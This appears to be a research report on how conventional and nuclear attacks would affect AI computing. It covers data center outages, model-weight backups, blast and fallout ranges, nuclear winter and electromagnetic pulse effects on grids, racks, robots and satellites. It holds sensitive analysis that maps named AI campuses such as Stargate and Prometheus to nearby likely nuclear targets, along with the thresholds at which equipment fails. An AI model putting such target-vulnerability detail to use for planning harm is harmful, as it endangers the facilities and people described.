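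Backing up data takes only spare drives and costs much less than backing up a running service, which takes processors, power and cooling that sit idle until something goes wrong. That is why Yandex could lose its services for days or weeks and still recover nearly all its data.

A model's weights are especially easy to protect with backups because they don't change once training ends. Backups of customer records, which change constantly, are always a little out of date. A developer can store identical copies of the weights on several continents long before a war, and a company that serves its model from many regions will already have done so.

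Running the model elsewhere is also easier than restoring Yandex was, because Yandex needed most of its capacity to serve millions of people at once. One copy of a frontier model needs so few processors that an AI company could stop serving nearly all its customers and still keep its model running somewhere. The outages of 2026 therefore make AI look more fragile than it is, at least while some well-equipped region remains at peace.

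### An attack on every region at once

Every successful recovery in 2026 relied on places that nobody had attacked. Amazon's customers moved to other regions. Yandex found reserve sites within days, and it still had three of its own data centers, working power and a government able to help. If all the regions had gone down together, the same backups might have survived with no computers available to read them. The events of 2026 don't show how long that would have lasted.

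The ease of disabling one data center is also weak evidence that anyone could disable them all. CEOBS reports more than 12,000 data centers in 179 countries. Even if each of the 27 attacks in the October estimate had hit a different one, they would have hit about 0.2 percent of the total. To disable the rest this way, an attacker would need thousands of successful strikes, many of them against countries with no part in the war and far beyond the range of its drones.

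Great powers at war could get around that problem by using weapons that do damage over a wide area, or by cutting off something that many data centers share, such as electricity. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid are a small example of the second approach. One such failure can stop hundreds of sites that no one aimed at, so having many sites gives much less protection.

Operators might also have much less time to respond in a nuclear exchange. Yandex had about a day between the Sasovo strike and the next one, and used it to move work to data centers that were still running. In a nuclear exchange, less than an hour might pass between the first warning and the last explosion. The lack of time would not matter for weights already copied abroad, but engineers might have no pause between attacks in which to rescue machines.

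## How much computing would nuclear explosions destroy directly?

One nuclear warhead could destroy any AI campus. Destroying most of the world's computing would be much harder, because severe blast damage reaches only a few kilometers and most countries have data centers.

### Warheads and data centers

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

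Russia has 1,796 deployed warheads, the United States about 1,770, France 280 and Britain 120. China has about 620 warheads in all, but it stores most of them separately from their missiles and may have only 34 deployed.

A country is unlikely to fire all its nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered, assumes that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, and the smaller ones use 400, 150 and one.

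The world has about 12,000 data centers, roughly as many as it has nuclear warheads. More than 4,500 of the data centers were in the United States in August, according to the website 1440. If 2,000 warheads each destroyed a different data center, about five in six data centers would remain. This estimate is crude because one warhead could destroy several neighboring data centers, and most data centers do little AI work.

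AI computing is much more concentrated. At the end of November, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity. The largest was Colossus 2, at an estimated 1,246 megawatts. The five largest sites are all in the United States and have 28 percent of the tracked capacity.

Hitting each of the 99 sites with one warhead would take less than 6 percent of Russia's deployed warheads, or about 16 percent of China's whole stockpile. But roughly half of the world's AI computing would remain because, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covers only about 46 percent of it, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

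Much of the rest is also in the countries most likely to fight. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing in large clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 percent, measured by power. Chinese sites are harder to locate. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

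Based on the 2025 shares, a war that destroyed every AI chip in both countries would leave about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a chip analysts use as a unit of computing power. A tenth of that would be about 1.7 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today.

### How far the blast reaches

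A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, a shock wave and radiation. Engineers measure the shock wave by its *overpressure*, the amount by which it raises air pressure above normal, usually in pounds per square inch (psi). At 5 psi, the force on a wall is about 3.5 tonnes per square meter.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, gives distances for a one-megaton warhead that explodes about 2.4 kilometers above the ground. Most modern warheads are less powerful, but the figures are easy to convert. The energy of the blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. The distance at which a given overpressure occurs therefore grows with the cube root of the yield:

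new distance = old distance × (new yield ÷ old yield)^(1/3)

The distance is proportional to the cube root of the yield, so an eighth of the yield halves the distance. The last column of the table applies this rule to a 125-kiloton warhead, which would explode at half the height.

| Overpressure | Typical damage | Distance at 1 megaton | Distance at 125 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 psi | Reinforced concrete buildings leveled | 1.3 km | 0.65 km |
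| 10 psi | Most factories and commercial buildings collapse | 4.8 km | 2.4 km |
| 5 psi | Light commercial buildings destroyed, heavier ones badly damaged | 7.0 km | 3.5 km |
| 3 psi | Walls of steel-frame buildings blown away | 9.5 km | 4.8 km |
| 1 psi | Some structural damage, flying glass and debris | 18.6 km | 9.3 km |

These figures apply to a real cluster, the New Albany Business Park near Columbus, Ohio. It contains part of Meta's 676-megawatt Prometheus, the fourth-largest AI data center in the world. While searching satellite images for Prometheus, researchers at Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers there.

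A one-megaton warhead exploding over the middle of the park would destroy or badly damage most buildings within 7 kilometers, an area of 154 square kilometers. A 125-kiloton warhead would do the same within 3.5 kilometers, an area of about 38 square kilometers. The larger warhead has eight times the yield but covers only four times the area, so an attacker can do more damage by dividing the same yield among several smaller warheads.

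One or two warheads might be enough to destroy even a spread-out campus. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as parts of the same data center if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart. If a one-megaton warhead exploded midway between two halls 10 kilometers apart, it would subject both to nearly 10 psi of overpressure, and they would probably collapse. A 125-kiloton warhead would produce a little less than 3 psi at each hall, which could strip the walls from a steel-frame hall and leave some of the racks standing.

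Those racks might still contain working chips, but the data center would be out of action. Flying debris can cut the pipes and cables of outdoor equipment. A repair crew with spare parts could perhaps restart part of the data center, as Yandex's engineers did after the drone strikes. But after a nuclear explosion, many of the people with those skills might be dead, and the roads might be impassable.

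### Heat and fire

The heat arrives before the shock wave. On a clear day, a one-megaton explosion can cause third-degree burns about 8 kilometers away, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Haze, hills and walls block much of the heat, so a technician inside a windowless hall would be far safer than one working on the cooling equipment outside. Unlike the reach of the blast, the distance at which heat causes a given burn grows with roughly the square root of the yield in clear air, so large warheads burn people and buildings beyond the area they flatten.

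Fire could destroy a data center that had survived the blast, since the building contains cables, plastics and batteries, and diesel for its generators is stored close by. Nobody can predict well how such fires would spread. The National Academies note that a shock wave can blow out flames started by the heat, but can also leave smoldering rubble that grows into a larger fire. The shock wave can also start new fires by damaging buildings. Fires after a nuclear attack might burn unchecked for days, even where the blast did only light damage, because firefighters were dead or had no water.

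### Fallout

*Fallout* is radioactive material that falls to the ground after the explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it draws up soil and debris, which fall over the next day or so, mostly downwind. A warhead that explodes high enough to spread its blast widely produces much less local fallout. An attacker would usually prefer such an explosion for destroying ordinary buildings, but would detonate the warhead on or near the ground to destroy a missile silo.

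Fallout is much more dangerous to a data center's staff than to its chips. A radiation dose of about 5 grays kills most people who don't get treatment, but ordinary electronics usually tolerate at least ten times as much. A data center 200 kilometers downwind of an explosion could keep running while it was too dangerous for people to go outside.

As a rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. The level after one hour drops to a tenth after seven hours, about a hundredth after two days, and a thousandth after two weeks. Technicians with food and water could shelter deep inside a concrete building while the radiation was strongest. But drivers couldn't safely deliver diesel during the first days, and cooling towers that draw in outside air might collect radioactive dust.

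The 2025 review says little about any of this, because Congress left fallout out of its scope.

### Which sites would be near the targets?

The number of AI sites destroyed in a war would depend mostly on where planners aimed. Targeting plans are among states' most closely held secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable*. The Federation is working with the Natural Resources Defense Council to estimate how many targets the United States may have in Russia and China.

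In a counterforce attack on the United States, the main targets would be missile silos on the northern plains, bomber and submarine bases, and command centers. Few large AI sites are next to these targets, so most would probably escape severe blast damage. Even if 1,000 one-megaton warheads exploded over the country with no overlap between their areas of severe blast damage, those areas would total about 154,000 square kilometers, or 1.6 percent of the country. With 125-kiloton warheads, the total would be 0.4 percent.

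OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the third-largest AI site in the world, is roughly 10 kilometers from Dyess Air Force Base. The Air Force keeps B-1 bombers at Dyess and plans to station the nuclear-capable B-21 there. A one-megaton explosion over the base would produce a little less than 3 psi at the campus, enough to wreck many of its buildings. A 125-kiloton explosion would produce slightly less than 1 psi, which might damage the cooling equipment but would leave most of the chips intact.

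Other sites are at more risk from fallout than from blast. Meta is building its Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, more than 150 kilometers east of the B-52 bomber base near Shreveport, which IBTimes UK's *Full List of 15 US Cities on Nuclear Target* includes among likely targets. No blast at the base would reach Hyperion, but a west wind could carry fallout there. Nebraska and Iowa each have four large AI sites and are often downwind of the missile fields around Cheyenne, Wyoming.

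A counterforce attack would not necessarily spare cities, because many counterforce targets are in them, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Google, for example, has a data center in Omaha, and US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear weapons, has its headquarters just outside the city. The article also argues that planners have options other than attacking forces or attacking populations.

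In an attack on cities and industry (countervalue targeting), an AI site's distance from a military base would matter much less, because the attacker could target the site itself. AI sites would be attractive targets because they may be important to the enemy's armed forces. The attack would probably also destroy many smaller data centers that were not targets, because they are in office districts and near major internet exchanges.

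There seems to be no public count of how many large AI sites are near likely targets. A reasonable guess is that the blasts from a pure counterforce attack would wreck only a handful of the 99, while a full attack on cities and industry could destroy nearly all of those in the countries at war.

Compared with an attack on military targets, a countervalue attack would also kill far more of the people who could repair damaged data centers. Cold War estimates collected by the Office of Technology Assessment suggest that an attack on American nuclear forces and other military targets would kill 14 to 27 percent of the population if people stayed where they were. If the attack also targeted the economy and the population, it would kill 60 to 88 percent. The Soviet arsenal of the time was much larger than Russia's is now, so a modern attack of either kind might kill fewer people.

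### Would burying the machines protect them?

Soil and rock protect a buried building from heat, fallout and explosions in the air. Some companies already run ordinary data centers in old mines and Cold War bunkers. An attacker would probably have to detonate a warhead on the ground nearby to destroy one. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a one-megaton surface explosion leaves a crater about 300 meters across and 60 meters deep, and the shock through the ground can crush tunnels beyond it. Armed forces also build weapons for such targets. In 2025 the United States completed the first B61-13, a bomb for "certain harder and large-area military targets", as Kristensen and Korda report.

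An attacker might be able to disable a buried data center without reaching its chips, because the data center still has to get rid of its heat. Large ones do this through exposed equipment on the surface. Storing the heat underground works only on a small scale. Warming the water in an Olympic swimming pool (about 2,500 cubic meters) by 40 degrees Celsius would absorb the heat of a 100-megawatt data center for about 70 minutes.

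The same pool could absorb the heat of a single 100-kilowatt rack for about 48 days. One rack can run a frontier model, so a government could keep a copy running in a deep bunker sealed off from the surface, if the bunker had its own power source. The United States and China could each protect a few racks this way, but not their main AI industries.

### Nuclear winter

Blast, fire and local fallout would do most of their damage in the countries at war, but smoke could affect the rest of the world. If many cities burned at once, their fires could send soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere. The soot there would absorb sunlight and warm the surrounding air, which would lift the soot higher. It could spread around the world and stay up for years, dimming the sunlight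 below.

The cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two to three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*. Land would cool faster than the oceans, but the oceans might stay cold for decades. The National Academies describe changes in rainfall within 10 to 14 days and damage to the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet light through. In the worst cases, sea life could lose up to half the light it needs for photosynthesis. Crops would suffer from cold, poor light and changes in rainfall at the same time, and farmers would have almost no time to switch to hardier ones.

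In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food*. They combined climate, crop and fishery models and assumed that international food trade would stop. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The energyskeptic blog post *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* gives a range of one to five billion deaths for the research as a whole.

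The figure of 5 billion assumes a very large war, in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. That is more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed countries now have deployed, and more than twice as many as in the largest scenario in the 2025 review.

Researchers mainly disagree about how much soot would get that high. In 2018, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated in more detail the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small warheads. They found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate would change little. Robock and other nuclear winter researchers objected that the simulated fire was based on a suburban area near Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square kilometer than a dense South Asian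 city.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would discredit. If smoke from the enemy's cities ruined the attacker's harvests too, even a successful first strike would be "self-assured destruction".

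That is a reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it doesn't show how much of a modern city would burn. Ross acknowledges that many of the uncertainties are real. Some of the civilian scientists who first studied nuclear winter had a political aim too, which was to change nuclear strategy.

The National Academies didn't choose between the two groups, run their own models or give a death toll. The studies they reviewed largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether city fires would put it there. They found that uncertainty grows at each step, from the choice of targets through the fires, smoke, climate and harvests to the response of society. They also noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist now. A United Nations panel is expected to publish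 its own assessment in 2027.

### The people who run the machines

Nuclear winter would do little direct harm to computers. Colder air would make them easier to cool, and although solar farms would produce less electricity, gas, nuclear and coal plants don't need sunlight. Nuclear winter would instead endanger the people computers depend on, including those in countries where no bomb fell.

Even a very large data center has at most a few hundred permanent staff, and a government that valued its AI could feed them from reserves for years. But those workers rely on many people outside the site, who also have families to feed. A government facing famine might also give farms, water pumps and hospitals priority over data centers for fuel and electricity.

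Famine would also take much longer than an explosion to affect the machines. Most countries have some stored food, and the worst cooling would come only in the second or third year. An AI system in an undamaged country could therefore run for months before hunger threatened its staff, unless its electricity failed first.

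## What would electromagnetic pulse do to computers, robots and satellites?

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space does no blast damage on the ground, but its high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) can disturb electrical equipment over an area the size of Australia. One weapon could reach every large AI site in a region, whereas destroying them by blast would take at least one warhead for most sites. The pulse's reach is far more certain than how much equipment it would break, which specialists have debated for decades.

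### How the pulse forms

HEMP requires an explosion at least about 30 kilometers up. It reaches the ground in three phases: E1, E2 and E3.

E1 begins with gamma rays, which the bomb releases in its first instant. Those traveling downward meet little air until they are about 25 to 35 kilometers above the ground, where most of E1 forms, according to Rabinowitz's *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*. There they knock electrons out of air molecules and drive them onward at close to the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making the electrons give off radio waves. Because the gamma rays and the radio waves travel together, electrons all along the way add to the same wave, which reaches the ground as one sharp pulse.

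Each fast electron frees about 30,000 slower ones as it moves through the air. The slower electrons make the air conductive, which weakens the pulse, so a weapon with ten times the yield produces less than ten times the E1.

E2 comes from gamma rays scattered in the air and others produced by the bomb's neutrons. It is much weaker than E1 and lasts longer. E3 arises when the explosion disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The fireball of electrically charged gas first pushes the field aside, and then a layer of heated, charged air rises and carries the field with it. These changes create a very weak electric field at the ground, which can last for minutes.

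The levels in the table are for existing threats and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023). The Department doubles them for possible future threats.

| Phase | Peak field | Duration | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 25,000 volts per meter | About 23 billionths of a second | Damage to electronics |
| E2 | 50 volts per meter | About 0.7 thousandths of a second | Surges like those from nearby lightning |
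| E3 | 0.04 volts per meter (40 volts per kilometer) | Up to hundreds of seconds | Currents in long power lines |

Ordinary lightning protection can usually handle E2, so most of the debate is about E1 and E3.

### How much ground one burst covers

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches every place with a clear line of sight to the explosion. If R is the radius of the Earth (about 6,371 kilometers) and h is the height of the burst, the distance along the ground to the edge of that area is:

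ground radius = R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h))

A burst 200 kilometers up has a line of sight to the ground within a radius of about 1,580 kilometers, an area of 7.8 million square kilometers. The radius is R × arccos(R ÷ (R + h)), where R is Earth's radius and h is the height of the burst. For this burst, the ratio is 0.9696 and its arccosine is 0.247 radians. At 100 kilometers up, the radius is about 1,120 kilometers and the area about 4 million square kilometers.

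A single nuclear burst 200 kilometers above the middle of the United States would have a line of sight to the world's four largest AI data centers, in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas and Ohio, but not to New York or San Francisco.

The field is also very uneven inside the circle. Over the United States, it would be strongest in an arc south of the point directly under the burst. It would be close to zero at a spot to the north, where the electrons move along the Earth's magnetic field instead of across it. Engineers call maps of the field smile diagrams because the pattern looks like a crooked smile. The peak figures in the table therefore apply to a small part of the area.

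E1 could reach countries that had no part in the war. A burst 200 kilometers above China's eastern coast would reach the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the world's advanced AI chips and much of its memory. But a burst at that height covers only 1.5 percent of the Earth's surface. It would take about 20 to cover all the land, even with no overlap and none of the coverage falling on the sea. The United States and Russia have enough weapons for that, but neither would have an obvious military reason to send a pulse over Brazil or Australia.

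### How cables turn a field into damage

A small device picks up little energy from E1 on its own, but a cable plugged into it picks up more and carries it into the device. The *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008), by the EMP Commission that Congress set up, estimates that typical Ethernet cables would carry surges of 100 to 700 amperes. A 200-foot cable would pick up about seven times as much as a 25-foot one. In electrical substations, surges on long exposed cables could exceed 20,000 volts.

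E1 is so short that making a wire longer than a few hundred meters adds little to the surge. E3 is different. Its field is weak, but it pushes current in nearly the same direction for seconds at a time, and the voltage keeps adding up along a power line:

voltage = field × length of line

A field of 25 volts per kilometer along a 200-kilometer line produces 5,000 volts, which is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of volts the line normally carries. But if the line and its ground connections have a resistance of 10 ohms, those 5,000 volts will drive 500 amperes through the transformers at each end.

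Power transformers work on alternating current, which reverses many times a second. Adding a nearly steady current saturates the transformer's iron core for part of every cycle, meaning the core can't hold any more magnetism. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current passing through it, and draws extra power from the grid to maintain its magnetic field. If hundreds of transformers do this at once, the voltage across a whole region can collapse.

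Solar storms have the same effect on a smaller scale. In March 1989, a storm with electric fields of roughly 2 volts per kilometer blacked out Quebec.

### The tests of 1962

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish. Rabinowitz, who worked at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that American utilities support, found much less electrical damage in Hawaii, about 1,300 kilometers away, than many later accounts describe. Between 1 and 3 percent of the streetlights on Oahu went out because fuses had opened, and crews easily restored them. Telephones, radio and television kept working, and the power company reported no tripped circuit breakers.

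Rabinowitz also argued that the usual figure for E1 was impossible, because a field of 50,000 volts per meter over the whole United States would contain about six times as much energy as all the gamma rays that produced it. This is a good objection to assuming that the peak field would occur everywhere, but current models don't use that assumption. Rabinowitz also thought it highly unlikely that the electrons would radiate in step. The standard theory predicts that they would, because the gamma rays that release them travel at the same speed as the radio wave.

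What happened in Hawaii in 1962 is a poor guide to what would happen in a modern city. Streetlights then had no microchips, and electronics were generally bulkier and tougher than today's.

The Soviet Union carried out its own high-altitude tests the same year over a large land area in Kazakhstan, and American researchers later obtained measurements from them. The Commission used these measurements to estimate that E3 could reach 85 volts per kilometer in the United States, about twice the Department of Energy's figure for existing threats.

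### What the EMP Commission tested

The Commission exposed equipment to artificial pulses and raised the strength in steps. It was especially concerned about industrial control systems, the small computers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits. All four that it tested, of types common in the power and pipeline industries, failed in some way. On a single unit, one port might be dead, another might work badly, and a third might be fine. Some gave false readings, such as showing a switch as on when it was off. Someone had to go and restart or replace many of them.

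In tests, computer networks began to malfunction at 4,000 to 8,000 volts per meter and were damaged at 8,000 to 16,000. Ordinary desktop computers were among the most fragile devices. The electronic relays that protect power lines were the most robust of the electronic devices, and old electromechanical relays were immune at every level tested.

Vehicles withstood the pulse better than people commonly expect. Of 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002, three stalled at field strengths of about 30,000 volts per meter or more. Their drivers could have restarted them. One car's dashboard electronics needed repair, 25 cars had minor problems such as blinking lights, and eight showed no effect. Three of 18 trucks stalled, and one of those needed towing. No car or truck that was switched off during the pulse had trouble afterward.

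The testers stopped increasing the field on a car as soon as it showed any abnormal response, even a minor one. A car whose dashboard lights blinked at a low level was never tested at the highest level, so the tests don't show whether it would have stalled there. The vehicles are now more than 20 years old, and newer ones rely far more on electronics.

The Commission concluded that an attack would almost certainly shut down the grid across the affected region. It warned that replacing some large equipment could take up to a year even in normal times, and that parts of the grid could be out of service for months to a year or more. Many people could die for lack of water, food and other basic services.

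### EPRI's answer

In April 2016, EPRI began a three-year study with 63 American utilities. Its engineers used a Los Alamos National Laboratory model of the E1 pulse from a one-megaton weapon exploding at an altitude of 200 kilometers, and they tested relays in their own laboratories.

EPRI (2017) reported that E3, the last and longest part of the pulse, would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of heat damage after a single burst. This is mainly because transformers are massive and warm up slowly, while E3 is over in minutes. In EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017), engineers simulated the grid for 112 seconds after a burst over each of 11 locations. For five locations the simulation broke down, which they took as a sign of voltage collapse across several states or more. Bursts over two other locations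 might have caused smaller collapses. None of the 11 bursts collapsed the whole country's grid.

The full study came out in April 2019. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research* (Horton, 2019) reports that it found a regional blackout was possible, but widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely. E1 could also damage relays and other electronics in substations, which would slow recovery. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, EPRI found no support for the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

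The study covered only the grid's high-voltage transmission system, leaving out power stations, local distribution lines and customers' equipment. Horton warned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* against concluding that EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything".

### The military reviewers' critique

According to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), nearly 200 specialists from the armed forces, government, universities and industry met in spring 2019 and began a technical review of EPRI's study. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's resulting *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* firmly supports the Commission's position.

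Many of the reviewers' objections concern the attack that EPRI assumed. A burst at a lower height could have produced a peak E1 almost three times as strong. EPRI's peak E3 was 35 volts per kilometer, compared with the Commission's 85. EPRI also assumed the attacker would use only one weapon.

As a rough rule, the Commission expected damage to increase about tenfold if the peak field doubled. EPRI found a smaller increase. It estimated that about 5 percent of the points where transmission lines end could have a damaged or disrupted relay at 25,000 volts per meter, and about 15 percent at 50,000.

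The two sides also disagree about how large a surge relays can withstand. The relays EPRI tested failed at injected surges of 15,000 to 80,000 volts, while earlier tests for the Commission had found problems at 3,000 to 5,000 volts. EPRI didn't name the models it tested, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the relays and how much from the test method.

The Task Force's best argument may be about how failures spread. To see whether E1 alone could bring down the grid, EPRI assumed that only 215 of about 21,500 affected line ends would disconnect at the same moment. The simulated grid stayed stable, but EPRI tested only one random selection of line ends and said it couldn't draw a firm conclusion. The 2003 blackout began with trees touching power lines and cut off 50 million people. EPRI's simulated attack disconnected about 40 percent as much demand as that blackout,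 on the same eastern grid.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The Task Force wants engineers to plan for a reasonable worst case and add a safety margin. That is sensible for protecting a grid, but it doesn't show what a typical attack would do. The worst cases also can't all happen together, since a lower burst that produces a stronger E1 reaches less ground.

In a war between great powers, though, EPRI's assumption of a single weapon is hard to defend. It suits an attack by a small state with a few missiles. Russia, China or the United States could explode several weapons over the same region, including some after repair crews had used up their spare parts.

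Even so, neither side's evidence suggests that a pulse would destroy most electronics. In the Commission's own tests, some equipment failed completely, some had temporary faults and some kept working. A regional blackout seems likely, and its length would depend mostly on how many damaged parts crews could find and replace.

### Newer models

Researchers at the American national laboratories have since tried to model E1's effects on a whole grid. May, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids*, used an artificial grid that resembles the one in Texas. They simulated three bursts over the center of each of the state's 254 counties, one at a time, and disconnected lines at random, with more failures close to the burst. On average, about 650 lines, or about a tenth of the total, had to fail before the model could no longer balance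 supply and demand.

This result shows how much damage the grid could take, not how much a pulse would cause. The failure pattern was a placeholder until a better damage model was ready. But a tenth is within EPRI's estimate that 5 to 15 percent of line ends would have relay trouble. The comparison is loose, because a damaged relay doesn't always disconnect its line, but it makes the Task Force's worry about E1 more plausible.

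Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024), in *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, explain why better damage models are hard to build. Testing is expensive, so one or two samples often have to represent a whole class of equipment. Testers also tend to hit the same sample with stronger and stronger pulses, which may weaken it before it fails. To compensate, their method combines the few test results with experts' estimates. They write that the vulnerability of the US grid is still "not well known".

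### Inside a data center

The walls of a data center would block some of E1. Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. The next table uses the Department of Energy's shielding figures to estimate the field, in volts per meter, that would remain inside at the two levels of E1 that EPRI used.

| Building | Shielding | Field inside if 25,000 outside | Field inside if 50,000 outside |
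|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete or masonry | Less than 10 decibels | More than 7,900 | More than 15,800 |
| Metal on all six sides | 20–30 decibels | 790–2,500 | 1,580–5,000 |
| Built to the US military standard | At least 80 decibels | 2.5 or less | 5 or less |

The computer networks the Commission tested began to malfunction at 4,000 volts per meter. By that measure, a concrete hall in the strongest part of the field could lose a lot of equipment, while a well-built metal one might lose little. The field would be weaker across most of the affected area.

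AI racks have some further advantages. Their metal cabinets block part of the pulse, although openings for air, pipes and cables let some in. Most of the long links between racks are optical fiber, which doesn't conduct electricity and so doesn't pick up a surge, but the electronics at each end can still fail. The copper cables that connect chips within a rack are only a meter or two long. There seem to be no public tests of a modern AI rack, so all of this is reasoning from older and simpler machines.

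The equipment around the racks is probably more vulnerable. Pumps, chillers and valves depend on the same kinds of industrial controllers that failed in the Commission's tests, and these controllers often connect to outdoor sensors through long copper cables. If the cooling stopped, the AI chips would probably shut themselves down before they overheated, leaving them unusable but intact.

Power equipment is exposed too. Surge protectors designed for lightning may react too slowly to E1. The Department of Energy warns that distorted current from E3 could disrupt or damage the uninterruptible power supplies that carry a data center through the first moments of an outage. Backup generators would normally be idle when the pulse arrived, which might help. But their controllers stay on to detect a power failure, and every generator on a site usually has the same model of controller. A site with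 hundreds of generators could handle a few random breakdowns, but a weakness in that controller could disable most of them.

Many faults would be easy to fix. The Department distinguishes between equipment that recovers by itself, equipment that works again after someone restarts it, and equipment that needs repair or replacement. A small staff could restart thousands of machines over a few days if they had electricity.

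Machines that are switched off and unplugged should do best, because they have no cables to collect a surge and no current of their own to make the damage worse. In the Commission's tests of power-line insulators, E1 caused a brief spark, and some insulators broke because the line's own current then followed the spark's path. Spare chips in a warehouse would probably survive, and so would a drive holding a model's weights.

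### Robots and vehicles

Nobody seems to have published HEMP tests of modern robots. A battery-powered mobile robot is in some ways like a car, because its wires are short and it isn't connected to the grid. A metal body or a metal building would also give it some shielding. The car tests suggest that many such robots would keep working or need only a restart. A robot that was charging when the pulse arrived would be at more risk, because its cable would connect it to the building's wiring.

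A factory robot arm is more like the industrial control systems that failed, because cables connect it to a control cabinet, sensors and other machines. A few broken controllers could stop a production line even if every arm was undamaged.

Failures of traffic lights and fuel pumps would also disrupt vehicles. Traffic lights began to malfunction at 1,000 to 5,000 volts per meter in the Commission's tests, and filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity. Modern locomotives are better shielded, but few spare computers exist for them, so some could be out of service for months.

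### Who has protection?

The American military standard MIL-STD-188-125-1 applies to ground facilities that must keep sending and receiving urgent orders during a nuclear war. A building that meets it is essentially a sealed metal box, with filters on every wire that enters and special openings for air and pipes.

Few civilian facilities have anything similar. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reports in *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* (Davis) that most operators don't consider electromagnetic pulse in their risk assessments or protect against it. The power industry has gone further. By November 2020, utilities were working to protect 19 American substations, according to EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*. Only one project, by CenterPoint Energy in Houston, was complete. It put the control equipment in a shielded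 module connected by fiber, and it passed tests at 50,000 volts per meter.

These projects were partly meant to find out what protection costs, because reliable figures were scarce. Some measures are simple, such as shielded cables, faster surge protectors and better grounding. The Commission thought that more careful installation could improve protection considerably at modest cost. Shielding an entire AI campus would be a much larger job, because coolant pipes and power cables have to pass through the walls in hundreds of places.

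But an owner who only wanted to keep a model running could shield a room for a single rack, with its own generator and cooling. A government or a large company could easily afford this, and armed forces that depend on AI have an obvious reason to do it.

### Satellites and orbital data centers

A nuclear explosion in space can disable satellites in two ways. The first is direct radiation, mainly X-rays, which can burn out circuits and damage solar panels. This affects only satellites in view of the explosion. According to the Commission, a given satellite in low orbit typically has a 5 to 20 percent chance of being in view, and even then it may be too far away to be damaged.

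The other way is slower and affects many more satellites. The explosion's radioactive debris and its neutrons release fast electrons as they decay. The Earth's magnetic field traps these electrons, which spiral around the field lines, bounce between the northern and southern hemispheres, and drift around the planet. They form a new belt of radiation or strengthen the natural belts. Every satellite that passes through the belt absorbs a little more radiation on each orbit, until its electronics fail.

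Twenty-one satellites were in orbit during the Starfish nuclear test or went up in the following weeks. Radiation from the test damaged eight of them badly enough to harm or end their missions. The fate of the other 13 isn't public.

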